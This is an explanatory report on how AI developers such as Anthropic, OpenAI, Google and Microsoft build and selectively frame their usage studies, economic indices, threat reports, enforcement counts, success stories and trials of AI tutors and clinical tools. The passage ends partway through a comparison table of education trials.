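# Selective disclosure in AI developers' reports on how their models are used

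## What AI companies publish about the use of their models

Companies that run AI chatbots record how people use them and publish some of that information. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish statistics on everyday use several times a year. Google and Microsoft have begun to do the same for Gemini and Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on people who tried to misuse their models and how the company responded. The companies choose what to release, and readers have little to check it against.

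When someone uses a chatbot, their request travels to a data centre, where the model produces an answer, and the company's systems can keep a log of both. The log sits on private computers, so a journalist cannot count its contents as they could count posts on a public website. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, "only AI providers have a direct view" of what people do with the tools. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) likewise describes the data as "concentrated in a handful of labs". Outside researchers can still survey users or study public collections of conversations, though Anthropic says the collections skew toward casual use.

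The companies also have incomplete information about how their models are used. Each company sees only the use of its own products, and people move between companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. A company's researchers may also be unable to use the content of some requests. Google's economists could count the requests that paying developers sent from each country, but did not have the text. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer has no log of that use.

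### Five kinds of publication

A usage study is a company's statistical report on what people do with its model, based on its own conversation logs. Software sorts a large sample of conversations by topic or purpose, and the company publishes the proportions. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025) did this for Microsoft with 37.5 million Copilot conversations and found that health was consistently the most common topic on phones. Other studies are narrower. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. *Google estudou milhões de prompts* (Fraga, 2026) describes Google's analysis of 2.1 million conversations with its image generator, Nano Banana, which found five broad uses, including marketing and education. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared about 2,000 people's use of Claude with how they were doing in life, and found that their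 wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

An economic index is a usage study that maps conversations to jobs, tasks, places or sectors. Companies repeat it at intervals, so readers can see how use changes over time. Anthropic published the first edition of its Economic Index in early 2025. Axios reported that the company took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept only those about work. Anthropic classed 57% of the use as augmentation, where person and model work together, and 43% as automation, where the model performs the task directly.

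Anthropic planned to repeat the exercise every six months but has published more often, with editions in January, March and June 2026. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from February 5 to 12. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) instead sampled conversations every day, which let it report that requests for recipes peak around 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice around 5 a.m.

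OpenAI (2026) introduced its counterpart, Signals, in February 2026 and promised quarterly updates. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* updated the country rankings for the second quarter. Google followed in July with *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, in which Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) matched 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April to more than 800 occupations and 4,000 work tasks. They also mapped use outside work to the categories of an official American survey of how people spend their time.

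A success story is a company's account of one customer, project or person who benefited from its model. It is not based on a sample, but it can show that something happened once, and how, which a table of percentages cannot. Companies sometimes present such stories and statistics together. OpenAI announced "user stories" as part of Signals from the start, and now describes the Signals website as a place for "data, research, and stories".

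A threat report is a company's account of selected cases in which people abused its model and the company stopped them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company produces one. Staff pick up suspicious activity through detection tools, outside partners or public sources. Investigators reconstruct what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards. It publishes the findings last, and only "when relevant". OpenAI also builds its threat reports from case studies.

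Enforcement statistics are counts of actions against abuse, such as accounts banned and appeals granted. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. In the same six months, banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

Microsoft's regular publication on AI adoption fits none of these definitions well. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* estimates how many people in each country use AI. Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage signals that its software sends back, and adjusts for factors such as internet access and its own share of the device market. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports the spring estimates, which put AI use at 17.8% of the working-age population worldwide, 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United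 States. These figures don't show what people used AI for.

The table shows what these four companies and two other large developers, Meta (which owns Facebook) and xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok), published about the use of their models as of early December 2026. A question mark means it is unconfirmed whether the company publishes such information, though it may well do so.

| Company | Usage studies and economic indices | Threat reports | Enforcement statistics |
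|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Economic Index, latest edition June 2026; single studies in between, latest December 2026 | Yes; "regular", with no stated interval | Every six months; latest for January–June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Signals, quarterly; latest October 2026 | Yes, since about early 2024; an edition in February 2026 | ? |
| Google | ATLAS, first edition July 2026, more planned; image study, November 2026 | ? | ? |
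| Microsoft | Copilot study, December 2025; diffusion report, quarterly, adoption only | ? | ? |
| Meta | ? | ? | ? |
| xAI | ? | ? | ? |

No entry in the table is a firm "no", because proving that a company never publishes something is much harder than finding what it does publish. The table has no column for success stories because companies publish them one customer at a time, with no regular schedule to record.

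AI companies publish most of this material voluntarily. One exception is Anthropic's report on content moderation in certain features of Claude.ai, which European Union law requires. Companies can set their own timetables for voluntary reports and depart from them. In mid-November 2026, the data page of Anthropic's Economic Index was still dated June 26.

### Counts, shares and samples

Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Six months later, the figure was 11.4 million, nearly eight times as high. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, or a much larger number of accounts, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

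To tell these apart, a reader needs the total number of accounts, which Anthropic does not give alongside the number of bans. If Claude had 100 million accounts in that half-year, Anthropic banned about one in nine of them, but if it had a billion, the figure is closer to one in ninety. The count also combines bans for breaching the policy on harmful use with bans for breaching the ordinary terms of service or the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so some of those banned may only have signed up from a country Anthropic does not serve.

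A prevalence is the share of all conversations, messages or users in which something occurs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) contains several. The company estimated from 250,000 conversations over one week that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and that 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%.

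That last figure means one conversation in 50,000. If it refers to the whole sample, it rests on about five conversations, and two or three more would have raised it by about half. The election figures are also given only as rates, so readers can't tell how many conversations they represent. If Claude handles ten million such conversations a week, 0.002% is 200 of them, but if it handles a billion, it is 20,000. The ban figures have the reverse problem, because they are counts published without a rate.

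The percentages also depend on what each company counts. OpenAI reports shares of messages, Anthropic mostly reports shares of conversations, and Microsoft's diffusion report gives shares of people. In a share of messages, a person who sends a thousand has a thousand times the weight of a person who sends one.

A usage study's sampling frame is the set of conversations that could have been counted. It depends on the product, plan, country and dates chosen, and on any exclusions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves. OpenAI leaves out company accounts and its coding tool Codex, and warns that the data therefore probably understate business and technical use. It also leaves out users who gave an age under 18 and those who declined to let OpenAI train on their conversations. Microsoft used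 no commercial or educational conversations for the Copilot study, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Releases Its First-Ever Copilot Usage Study*.

Some companies also remove certain conversations from the sample before analysis. For the first Economic Index, Anthropic kept only conversations about work, so the data can show which kinds of work people do with Claude but not how much of their use is work.

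Differences in sampling and categories can make two accurate figures seem contradictory. Iscenko and colleagues classified 14% of conversational use of Google's AI as work and 86% as outside work. In Anthropic's June data, personal use made up only about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Claude may attract more people with work to do, but the samples also differ. Google's includes AI Mode, a form of web search, while Anthropic's includes Cowork, which people use for long tasks. Anthropic also puts coursework in a separate category. Readers cannot tell from the two percentages alone how much of the gap comes from the users and how much from the way each company drew its sample.

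### Selective disclosure and where it happens

Selective disclosure means publishing some true information while withholding other information that would change the reader's understanding. Every published figure may match the usage logs exactly, whereas anyone with access to the logs could refute a false figure.

The term "selective disclosure" does not imply a motive. A company may leave something out to protect its users' privacy, or because nobody there thought to look for it. No report can contain everything, so an omission counts only if knowing the missing fact would change how a reader sees the matter.

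A company decides what to measure, which conversations to include in the sample, which results to release, and how to word them.

Suppose a company called Tern runs a chatbot and wants to tell the public how people use it. It measures the task in each conversation but not the quality of the answer. It samples 100,000 conversations from its paid plan and none from its free plan, then filters out the 60,000 that are unrelated to work. Of the remaining 40,000, 24,000 are writing tasks and another 2,000 are requests for fake customer reviews. Tern publishes the figure for writing but not the figure for fake reviews. It could report that 24% of sampled conversations on the paid plan were writing tasks for work, but instead it reports that writing accounts for 60% of work conversations on the paid plan.

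Both sentences describe the same 24,000 conversations, and both are true. If Tern had written 80%, that would have been false. A reader learns that people mostly use Tern at work to write, but has no way to learn about the free plan, the fake reviews or the quality of the answers. Tern might have had a decent reason for each choice. The free plan may have been technically awkward to include, and the company may have wanted to avoid prompting others to write fake reviews.

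Real publications involve the same choices about what to measure and what to release, and these choices are often visible to readers. Iscenko and colleagues state that their data capture what people do with AI, but not whether it saved them time or met their needs. Their sample includes a free route for developers but omits the content of paid traffic. It also omits products such as Google Translate and the Workspace office suite. To protect privacy, their software discarded any group of similar conversations from fewer than ten users, which also removes anything that only a few people do.

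Differences in wording are easiest to see where a company describes one result twice. In the ATLAS paper, the occupations in which Google found some use of AI represent "just above 88%" of American employment. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), the announcement on Google's blog the same day, rounds this slightly, to 90%. The choice of which number to put next to it matters more, because the same data show that in the median occupation with any AI use, people use it for only 21% of the tasks. Google printed both figures in both places. Someone who saw only the 90% would have a very different idea of how far AI has spread at work from someone who saw only the 21%.

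## How usage studies are made, and the companies' case for them

Companies have a language model read users' conversations and then publish the totals, because staff could not read a million conversations and few users would want them to. Anthropic has described its method in detail, down to the wording of the prompts, so readers can follow it from start to finish. Its tool, Insights, was called Clio until August 2026. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), introduced the tool as something like Google Trends for chatbot conversations, and the research paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explained how it works.

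### Insights, step by step

A run starts with a sample. To get a general picture of how people used Claude, Tamkin and colleagues drew a million Free and Pro conversations at random from October 17 to 24, 2024. Each conversation was equally likely to be selected, whatever its length. To compare languages, they instead picked Claude's replies at random and then kept one entry per conversation. This makes a conversation with forty replies about forty times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one, so a long coding session counts for more than a quick question. Both methods are sound, but they can produce different estimates of how much of Claude's use is coding.

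Claude then answers a set of questions, or facets, about each conversation. These include what the user wants overall, the language of the conversation, and how worrying it is for safety on a scale of 1 to 5. For open-ended facets, Claude is prompted to write a summary of at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns, and to "assume neither good nor bad faith". The grouping that follows uses these summaries, not the conversations themselves, so it cannot recover details the summaries left out.

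To group the summaries, a second model turns each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents it as a point in space. Summaries with similar meanings end up close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Analysts choose k to suit the size of the sample, and it can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret because knowing them would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed. They also say that kinds of conversation overlap, so the boundaries between clusters depend partly on the settings.

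Claude names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then sorts the clusters under broader headings. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. One user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Insights put the request in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", two levels below the top-level heading "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs". Someone who saw only the top level would think the user had asked for a marketing strategy.

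Insights has four safeguards for private information. Claude is instructed to leave it out when summarizing conversations. The software then discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Claude is instructed again to leave out private information when naming clusters, and finally it checks every cluster description and removes any that could still identify someone. The safeguards cover individuals and small groups, such as a business with 15 employees. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. A model judged which texts contained private information. Tamkin and colleagues had first tested it on 1,237 examples with known answers, and it was right 98% of the time.

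The minimum cluster sizes also remove unusual uses from the results, which matters most when a company wants to measure harm.

Tamkin and colleagues checked the accuracy of Insights at each stage. Human reviewers read 200 conversations alongside Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes came in long conversations on several subjects, where Claude left out some of the requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

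The team also tested the whole process at once. They had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages, then ran them through Insights. It put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. For a similar set on 18 harmful or unethical topics, the figure was 84%. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because people change the subject. The researchers also gave Insights the list of topics in this test. When it generated its own headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

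An accuracy of 94% is good enough for large topics but not for very small ones. Suppose Insights misplaces 6% of conversations and scatters them evenly over the other 19 topics. A topic that makes up 5% of conversations loses about as many as it gains, so it is still measured at 5%. A topic that makes up 0.1% is measured at about 0.4%, because most of the conversations counted under it belong to other topics. Real errors won't scatter so evenly, but the smallest percentages in a usage study still deserve the most doubt.

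Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices. The cost of computing is therefore unlikely to explain why a company leaves a question out of its usage study.

### From conversations to jobs

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Insights with a ready-made list of categories for the first Economic Index. The list comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves, which contains nearly 20,000 task descriptions.

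The researchers first had Claude answer yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" and dropped every conversation that got a no. The word "possibly" made this filter permissive, and Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the remaining conversations were not work. Someone planning their own meals could pass because dietitians plan meals, and someone planning a holiday could pass because travel agents plan holidays. The first edition therefore describes conversations that resemble paid work, whether or not the user was working. Outside researchers have since tested the filter.

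The list of tasks was too long for Claude to consider at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below them, and the individual tasks at the bottom. Claude chose a branch at each level until it reached a single task. When several occupations shared a task, the researchers split its conversations equally among them, so 300 conversations about a task common to three occupations added 100 to each.

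Human reviewers checked 150 of these matches. They accepted 95.3% at the top level but only 86% at the level of the individual task, so about one task label in seven was wrong. Errors at that rate have little effect on the finding that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use, but they make claims about any particular task much less reliable. The O*NET list is part of the problem. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* that its tasks often bundle several activities, so it can be hard to tell which of them applies in a given case.

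Handa and colleagues also measured how far AI had spread within each occupation. They found AI use in at least a quarter of tasks for about 36% of occupations, and in at least three quarters of tasks for about 4%. They counted a task if it appeared in at least 15 of a million sampled conversations, from at least five accounts. This low threshold is enough to show that some people use Claude for a task, but not whether most people in the occupation do. The results also depend on sample size, since more tasks would have reached 15 conversations in a larger sample.

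In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that about 49% of jobs had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% earlier. The 49% figure is cumulative across editions, so it cannot fall, and some of the increase would have come simply from collecting more samples.

Claude sorted conversations into five patterns to separate augmentation from automation. Handa and colleagues counted two as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and takes the result. In a feedback loop, the user reports back on what happened, for example by pasting in one error message after another. The other three counted as augmentation: refining work with Claude, learning about something, and having Claude check work the user has already done. Reviewers agreed with 90.7% of the labels in a sample of 150.

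These labels cover only what happens in the chat window. A person who asks for a finished letter and then rewrites half of it in a word processor counts as automating. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and say the true share of augmentation may be higher than the 57% they found.

Very similar requests can also fall into different patterns. In one example of refining work together, which counts as augmentation, a user likes a draft marketing strategy but asks for some concrete metrics. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic illustrates a feedback loop, which counts as automation, with a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it more casual.

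### What later editions changed

The balance between augmentation and automation has moved back and forth. In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic (2025) reported that automation had overtaken augmentation in August. Directive conversations alone had grown from 27% in January to 39%. By November, directive conversations had fallen to 32%, and augmentation led again by 52% to 45%. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation but that the August figures had overstated its speed. Each of these editions used conversations from a single week, and so few weeks of data make it hard to tell a trend from a temporary change.

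The January edition also introduced five new measures, which Anthropic calls economic primitives: the complexity of the task, the skill it takes, its purpose, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, and whether Claude succeeds. Claude produces them by answering the same questions about every conversation in the sample. It labels the purpose of each conversation as work, personal use or coursework, which let Anthropic report on the conversations its original filter was meant to remove.

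In November 2025, 35% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and 19% were coursework. In February 2026, 42% were personal and 12% were coursework. If nearly every conversation was labeled personal, coursework or work, then work made up about 46% in both months.

Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays in some countries, and some of the rise in personal use to newer, more casual users. It can't say how much of either change will last. The March edition also records a move of coding work from Claude.ai to the company's interface for developers, which the coding tool Claude Code uses. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. When a programmer moves from the chat window to Claude Code, their work therefore drops out of the Claude.ai figures and is counted many times in the figures for the developer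 interface.

The measure of success needs particular care because Claude itself rates whether its conversations succeeded. In the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. When Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task, the gap narrowed to about 3 points. Its ratings are based only on the transcript, however, which may not show the mistake when a user accepts a wrong answer and leaves satisfied.

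The daily samples behind the June edition also showed a surge in conversations about tax. On April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, such conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample would have either missed this surge or made tax look like one of the main uses of Claude.

Anthropic also began to label what each conversation produces. About 17% of conversations produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. More than 80% of the conversations that produced recipes, guidance or creative writing were personal, while about 80% of those that produced marketing content were for work.

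The June edition made comparison with the earlier ones harder in one respect, because it combines ordinary chat with Cowork, whereas the February figures cover Claude.ai. Its weekday and weekend figures for personal use average roughly 39% if every day counts equally, compared with 42% in February. People may have used Claude less for personal matters, or the change in products may account for the whole difference.

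Anthropic also ran a survey, because logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. Large majorities reported gains in the speed, scope and quality of their work, and 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their jobs within a year. The respondents were far from typical. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American employment, and only 12% were women.

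### OpenAI's and Microsoft's studies

In September 2025, a team from OpenAI and Harvard published the company's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and had models label messages from them, so that no person needed to read any. The sample came from the Free, Plus and Pro plans and excluded business and university plans. Like Signals, it also excluded users who gave an age under 18 or had opted out of training.

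Chatterji and colleagues found that 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier. The number of work messages also grew, but more slowly. They attribute the shift mainly to changes in what existing users did with ChatGPT, and less to new users. They also found that users asked for information or advice in about half of messages, asked ChatGPT to do something in about 40%, and expressed something without wanting either in the rest.

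Other researchers have reused these labels. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies them to Australian conversations in WildChat and prints the classification prompts. The model must decide whether the user's last message is likely to relate to "doing some work/employment". The example of work is a request to rewrite a complaint to the human resources department, and the example of non-work is a question about whether ice reduces pimples. There is no third option, so a student's essay should count as non-work.

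A study of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), gives some idea of how reliable such labels are. Its researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was a high 0.82 for the purpose of a conversation (work, coursework or personal), but only 0.55 for the user's intent. When the model labelled something as "expressing", the human labellers agreed about a third of the time. OpenAI's own classifier may do better or worse, but a model seems to be much better at recognising work than at telling what a person wants from a conversation.

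OpenAI's quarterly Signals series continues this kind of study, but it also covers Go, a cheaper plan that the 2025 study did not include. A trend line joining the two would therefore reflect the change in the plans covered as well as any change in users' behaviour.

Microsoft's Copilot studies use still other categories. Costa-Gomes and Spielman sorted conversations by topic and tracked them by hour and device. Health was the leading topic on phones throughout the day. On desktop computers, work and careers overtook technology as the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. In *Working with AI* (2025), another Microsoft team, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, matched 200,000 Copilot conversations to work activities from O*NET. They labelled what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's activity is operating office equipment,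 and the AI's is teaching someone to use it. Anthropic's first Economic Index assigned such a conversation a single task.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, uses the label "market work" for paid work, job hunting and any project outside school that could raise a person's earning power, such as a personal website. Schoolwork has its own label, but PhD students count as doing market work.

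### Why the results are hard to compare

If a doctoral student asks a chatbot to fix a chart for a thesis, the prompt in the Microsoft Research study classifies the request as market work. Under the labels Anthropic has used since January 2026, it would probably count as coursework. OpenAI asks a model whether the conversation relates to work or employment, and the model could reasonably answer either way. The Economic Index's original filter would have kept the conversation and matched it to a task from some occupation, perhaps statistician, without indicating that the user was a student.

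Choices like these can change a headline figure substantially. In June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, and in November 2025, 35% of Claude.ai conversations were personal. OpenAI's figure includes schoolwork and Anthropic's does not. Adding coursework raises Anthropic's figure to 54%, which narrows the gap from 38 percentage points to 19. Some of the remaining gap is probably real, because Claude has many programmers among its users, and some may arise because OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations.

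Rankings of topics are even less comparable than percentages, because a topic's position depends on how finely a company has divided the others. Health can come first on Copilot partly because it is a category of its own. Chatterji and colleagues put health advice under a broad heading called practical guidance, along with tutoring and how-to questions, so health can't come first in their main ranking, however often people ask ChatGPT about it.

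Results can differ widely between products, even within one company and one group of users. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, Anthropic's study of scientific research found that data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code. Either figure would accurately describe how much scientists use Anthropic's models for data analysis, provided the reader knew which product it covered.

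### The companies' case

The companies' best argument is that nobody else can do this work. People surveyed about their AI use forget some of it and may prefer not to mention other parts. Public collections of conversations contain real requests, but from an unusual set of people. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Insights on WildChat, one such collection, they found many requests for text to feed into an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, many people were testing what the models would refuse. Neither pattern stood out on Claude.ai, where the main uses were coding, writing and research. A government that based its training programmes on the public collections would design them for the wrong users.

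Privacy is a strong reason not to release the logs themselves. If about one conversation in ten contains private information, publishing a million conversations would expose private information in about 100,000 of them. Removing names would not be enough, because a few details about a small business can identify its owner. Aggregated results avoid most of this risk but leave out detail that outsiders would like to have.

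Privacy does not, however, explain which aggregated results a company chooses to publish. Once Claude has labelled every conversation and the software has removed the small clusters, a table about one subject is generally no more revealing than a table about another. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies also face competitive pressure to keep usage data to themselves, even when releasing it would be in the public interest, because rivals could learn about the companies' customers from it. On this view, a company that publishes a usage study risks helping its rivals.

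The companies can also say that they state the limits of their work. Handa and colleagues warn that their sample covers seven days and two plans, that O*NET describes American jobs, and that they cannot see what people do with Claude's answers. Anthropic has also corrected itself in public. In January 2026, it estimated that use of Claude per person would even out across American states within two to five years. Two months later, after another round of data, it revised this to five to nine years, even though the slower estimate made the spread of its product look less impressive. The weakness of this defence is that few people read the limitations section, so the warnings help researchers who work through the paper but do little for people who see one percentage in a headline.

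Anthropic has released data with the Economic Index since the first edition, and the January 2026 release included breakdowns by country and region. Outsiders can use these files to recalculate the published shares or combine them with employment statistics, but they can't check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly, because the files contain only totals. The published prompts partly make up for this, because anyone can run them on a public collection of conversations and see how often a person would agree with the model, much as the researchers in the four-country study did with their own labels.

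The last part of the case is that without usage studies, a debate about AI and jobs would depend on surveys, forecasts and whichever stories happened to spread. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found "remarkably little public data" on how people used AI models. Forecasts can identify tasks a model might be able to do, but only usage data can show whether anyone has asked it to do them. Handa and colleagues tested one such forecast, which had predicted heavy use in healthcare, and found little sign of it on Claude.ai at the time. A sample of a million conversations, though imperfect, is better evidence on a point like that than a handful of anecdotes.

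This is a good argument for publishing usage studies, but it doesn't settle who should choose the questions. Anthropic accepts that AI companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions and not those of other researchers. In a 2026 pilot, it let three outside groups design their own studies.

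## Success stories and company-run trials

Usage logs can't show whether an answer helped anyone. To argue that their models do good, AI companies publish success stories and, less often, run trials that compare people with access to a model to people without it.

### OpenAI's health report

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) covers how Americans use ChatGPT for health care. Worldwide, more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care. One in four of its 800 million regular users asks about it in a given week, and more than 40 million do so every day. OpenAI gave the report to one news outlet first. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), the analysis draws on anonymized conversations and a survey of ChatGPT users, who use it to decode medical bills, appeal insurance denials and sometimes diagnose themselves.

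OpenAI also chose success stories to go with the numbers. All the cases listed in BestHub's *How ChatGPT Is Transforming US Healthcare*, a summary of the report, went well. They include those of immunologists who explored a drug for rare food allergies, a biotech firm that sped up its research on reprogramming cells, and a doctoral student who had ChatGPT write code for analysing brain data.

BenefitsPRO (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT supports patients and providers "for better health outcomes". The usage figures don't measure health outcomes. They give the share of messages that concern health, but not the share of answers that were right, or how the same people would have managed with a search engine or a call to a nurse. The success stories, like the cases in threat reports, are given without a total to compare them with.

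OpenAI used the report to ask for clearer rules on AI medical devices, so that regulation would not stifle innovation, and promised a fuller policy blueprint. It launched ChatGPT Health the same month (TechBriefly, 2026). By late February, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, had tested how well ChatGPT Health judges the urgency of a patient's condition. One of them, Girish Nadkarni, said that its alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", a problem that counting health messages could not have revealed.

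### One infant and 9,600 patients

Companies have a good reason to tell individual stories. A general-purpose tool helps many people in small ways, such as understanding a hospital bill, and these benefits do not make the news.

Michigan Public (2026) reports one such story, chosen by a journalist rather than a company. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits AI Consult, a tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. The story shows what the tool did, at what point in the visit, and what a person then had to do, whereas a usage study would count the same event as one more request for clinical support.

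Researchers have also tested AI Consult in a randomized trial, where chance decides who gets the tool so that the groups should otherwise be alike. University of Birmingham experts ran the trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, according to the university's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better notes, but their patients did not do significantly better in the short term. ReachMD reports treatment failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

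Njeri's story and the trial are compatible. If the tool had caught one such heart defect among the roughly 4,800 patients in its group, the failure rate would have changed by about 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between the two groups. A trial of this size can therefore miss a rare benefit, which supports the companies' case for telling stories. It can also miss a rare harm, such as a clinician dropping a correct diagnosis because the tool disagrees, and a company has little reason to publish a story about that.

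The choice of outcome also matters. OpenAI had earlier worked with Penda Health, which runs the clinics, on a study of 39,849 visits. OpenAI's stated aim was to help close the gap between what models can do and how people use them. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The randomized trial did not find that patients were healthier in the short term, although fewer errors should lead to better health.

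The main objection to success stories is that a chosen success shows what is possible, not what is usual. For example, the University of Maryland piloted an AI study assistant in a limited number of classes. In the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, Axel Persaud, who oversaw the pilot, described the anecdotal reports as "pretty good". The university then ran a randomized trial, and the classes with the assistant got lower grades.

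### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

In education, Google has gone well beyond publishing success stories. Google and its partner Fab AI ran a trial for *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), randomly assigning 48 mathematics classrooms in 12 schools either to ordinary lessons or to using Guided Learning in half their lessons. Guided Learning is a Gemini feature that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. Google registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering measure later. It also hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

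After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, a gain that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no gain to nearly twice the estimate.

Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), converts the result into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress but leaves out the interval, which makes the result sound more certain. At the more generous end of that conversion, the interval would run from about two months to more than three years of progress.

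Ghahramani also compares the 69% of students who met the target for using Gemini with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software. But these students' use was hardly voluntary, because their teachers put Gemini into timetabled lessons. A monitor at each school also charged the devices and fixed technical problems.

To its credit, Google reported in both places that students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most, which is the opposite of what it hopes to achieve. Outsiders can compare the report with the registered plan, but they can't redo the analysis because the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists no data as available, either publicly or on request.

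Google publicised the result alongside other things it was promoting. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* presented it as one of two studies demonstrating AI's "positive profound effect", and Google released both studies alongside new AI training for teachers. *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* presented the trial in connection with a London meeting of education ministers. Google Cloud cites it on a page about LearnLM, Google's programme of AI for education.

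### Two trials outside the AI companies

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning site Khan Academy, on middle-school students in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics. The students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the tutor. The median student wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the gain probably came from the extra practice.

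The Maryland trial had worse results. For *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add the university's study assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to their courses. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

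| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Google and Fab AI, with funding from Google.org and the Gates Foundation | Researchers at the University of Toronto and a consultancy, with funding from foundations and Canadian research councils | The University of Maryland, which built the tool |
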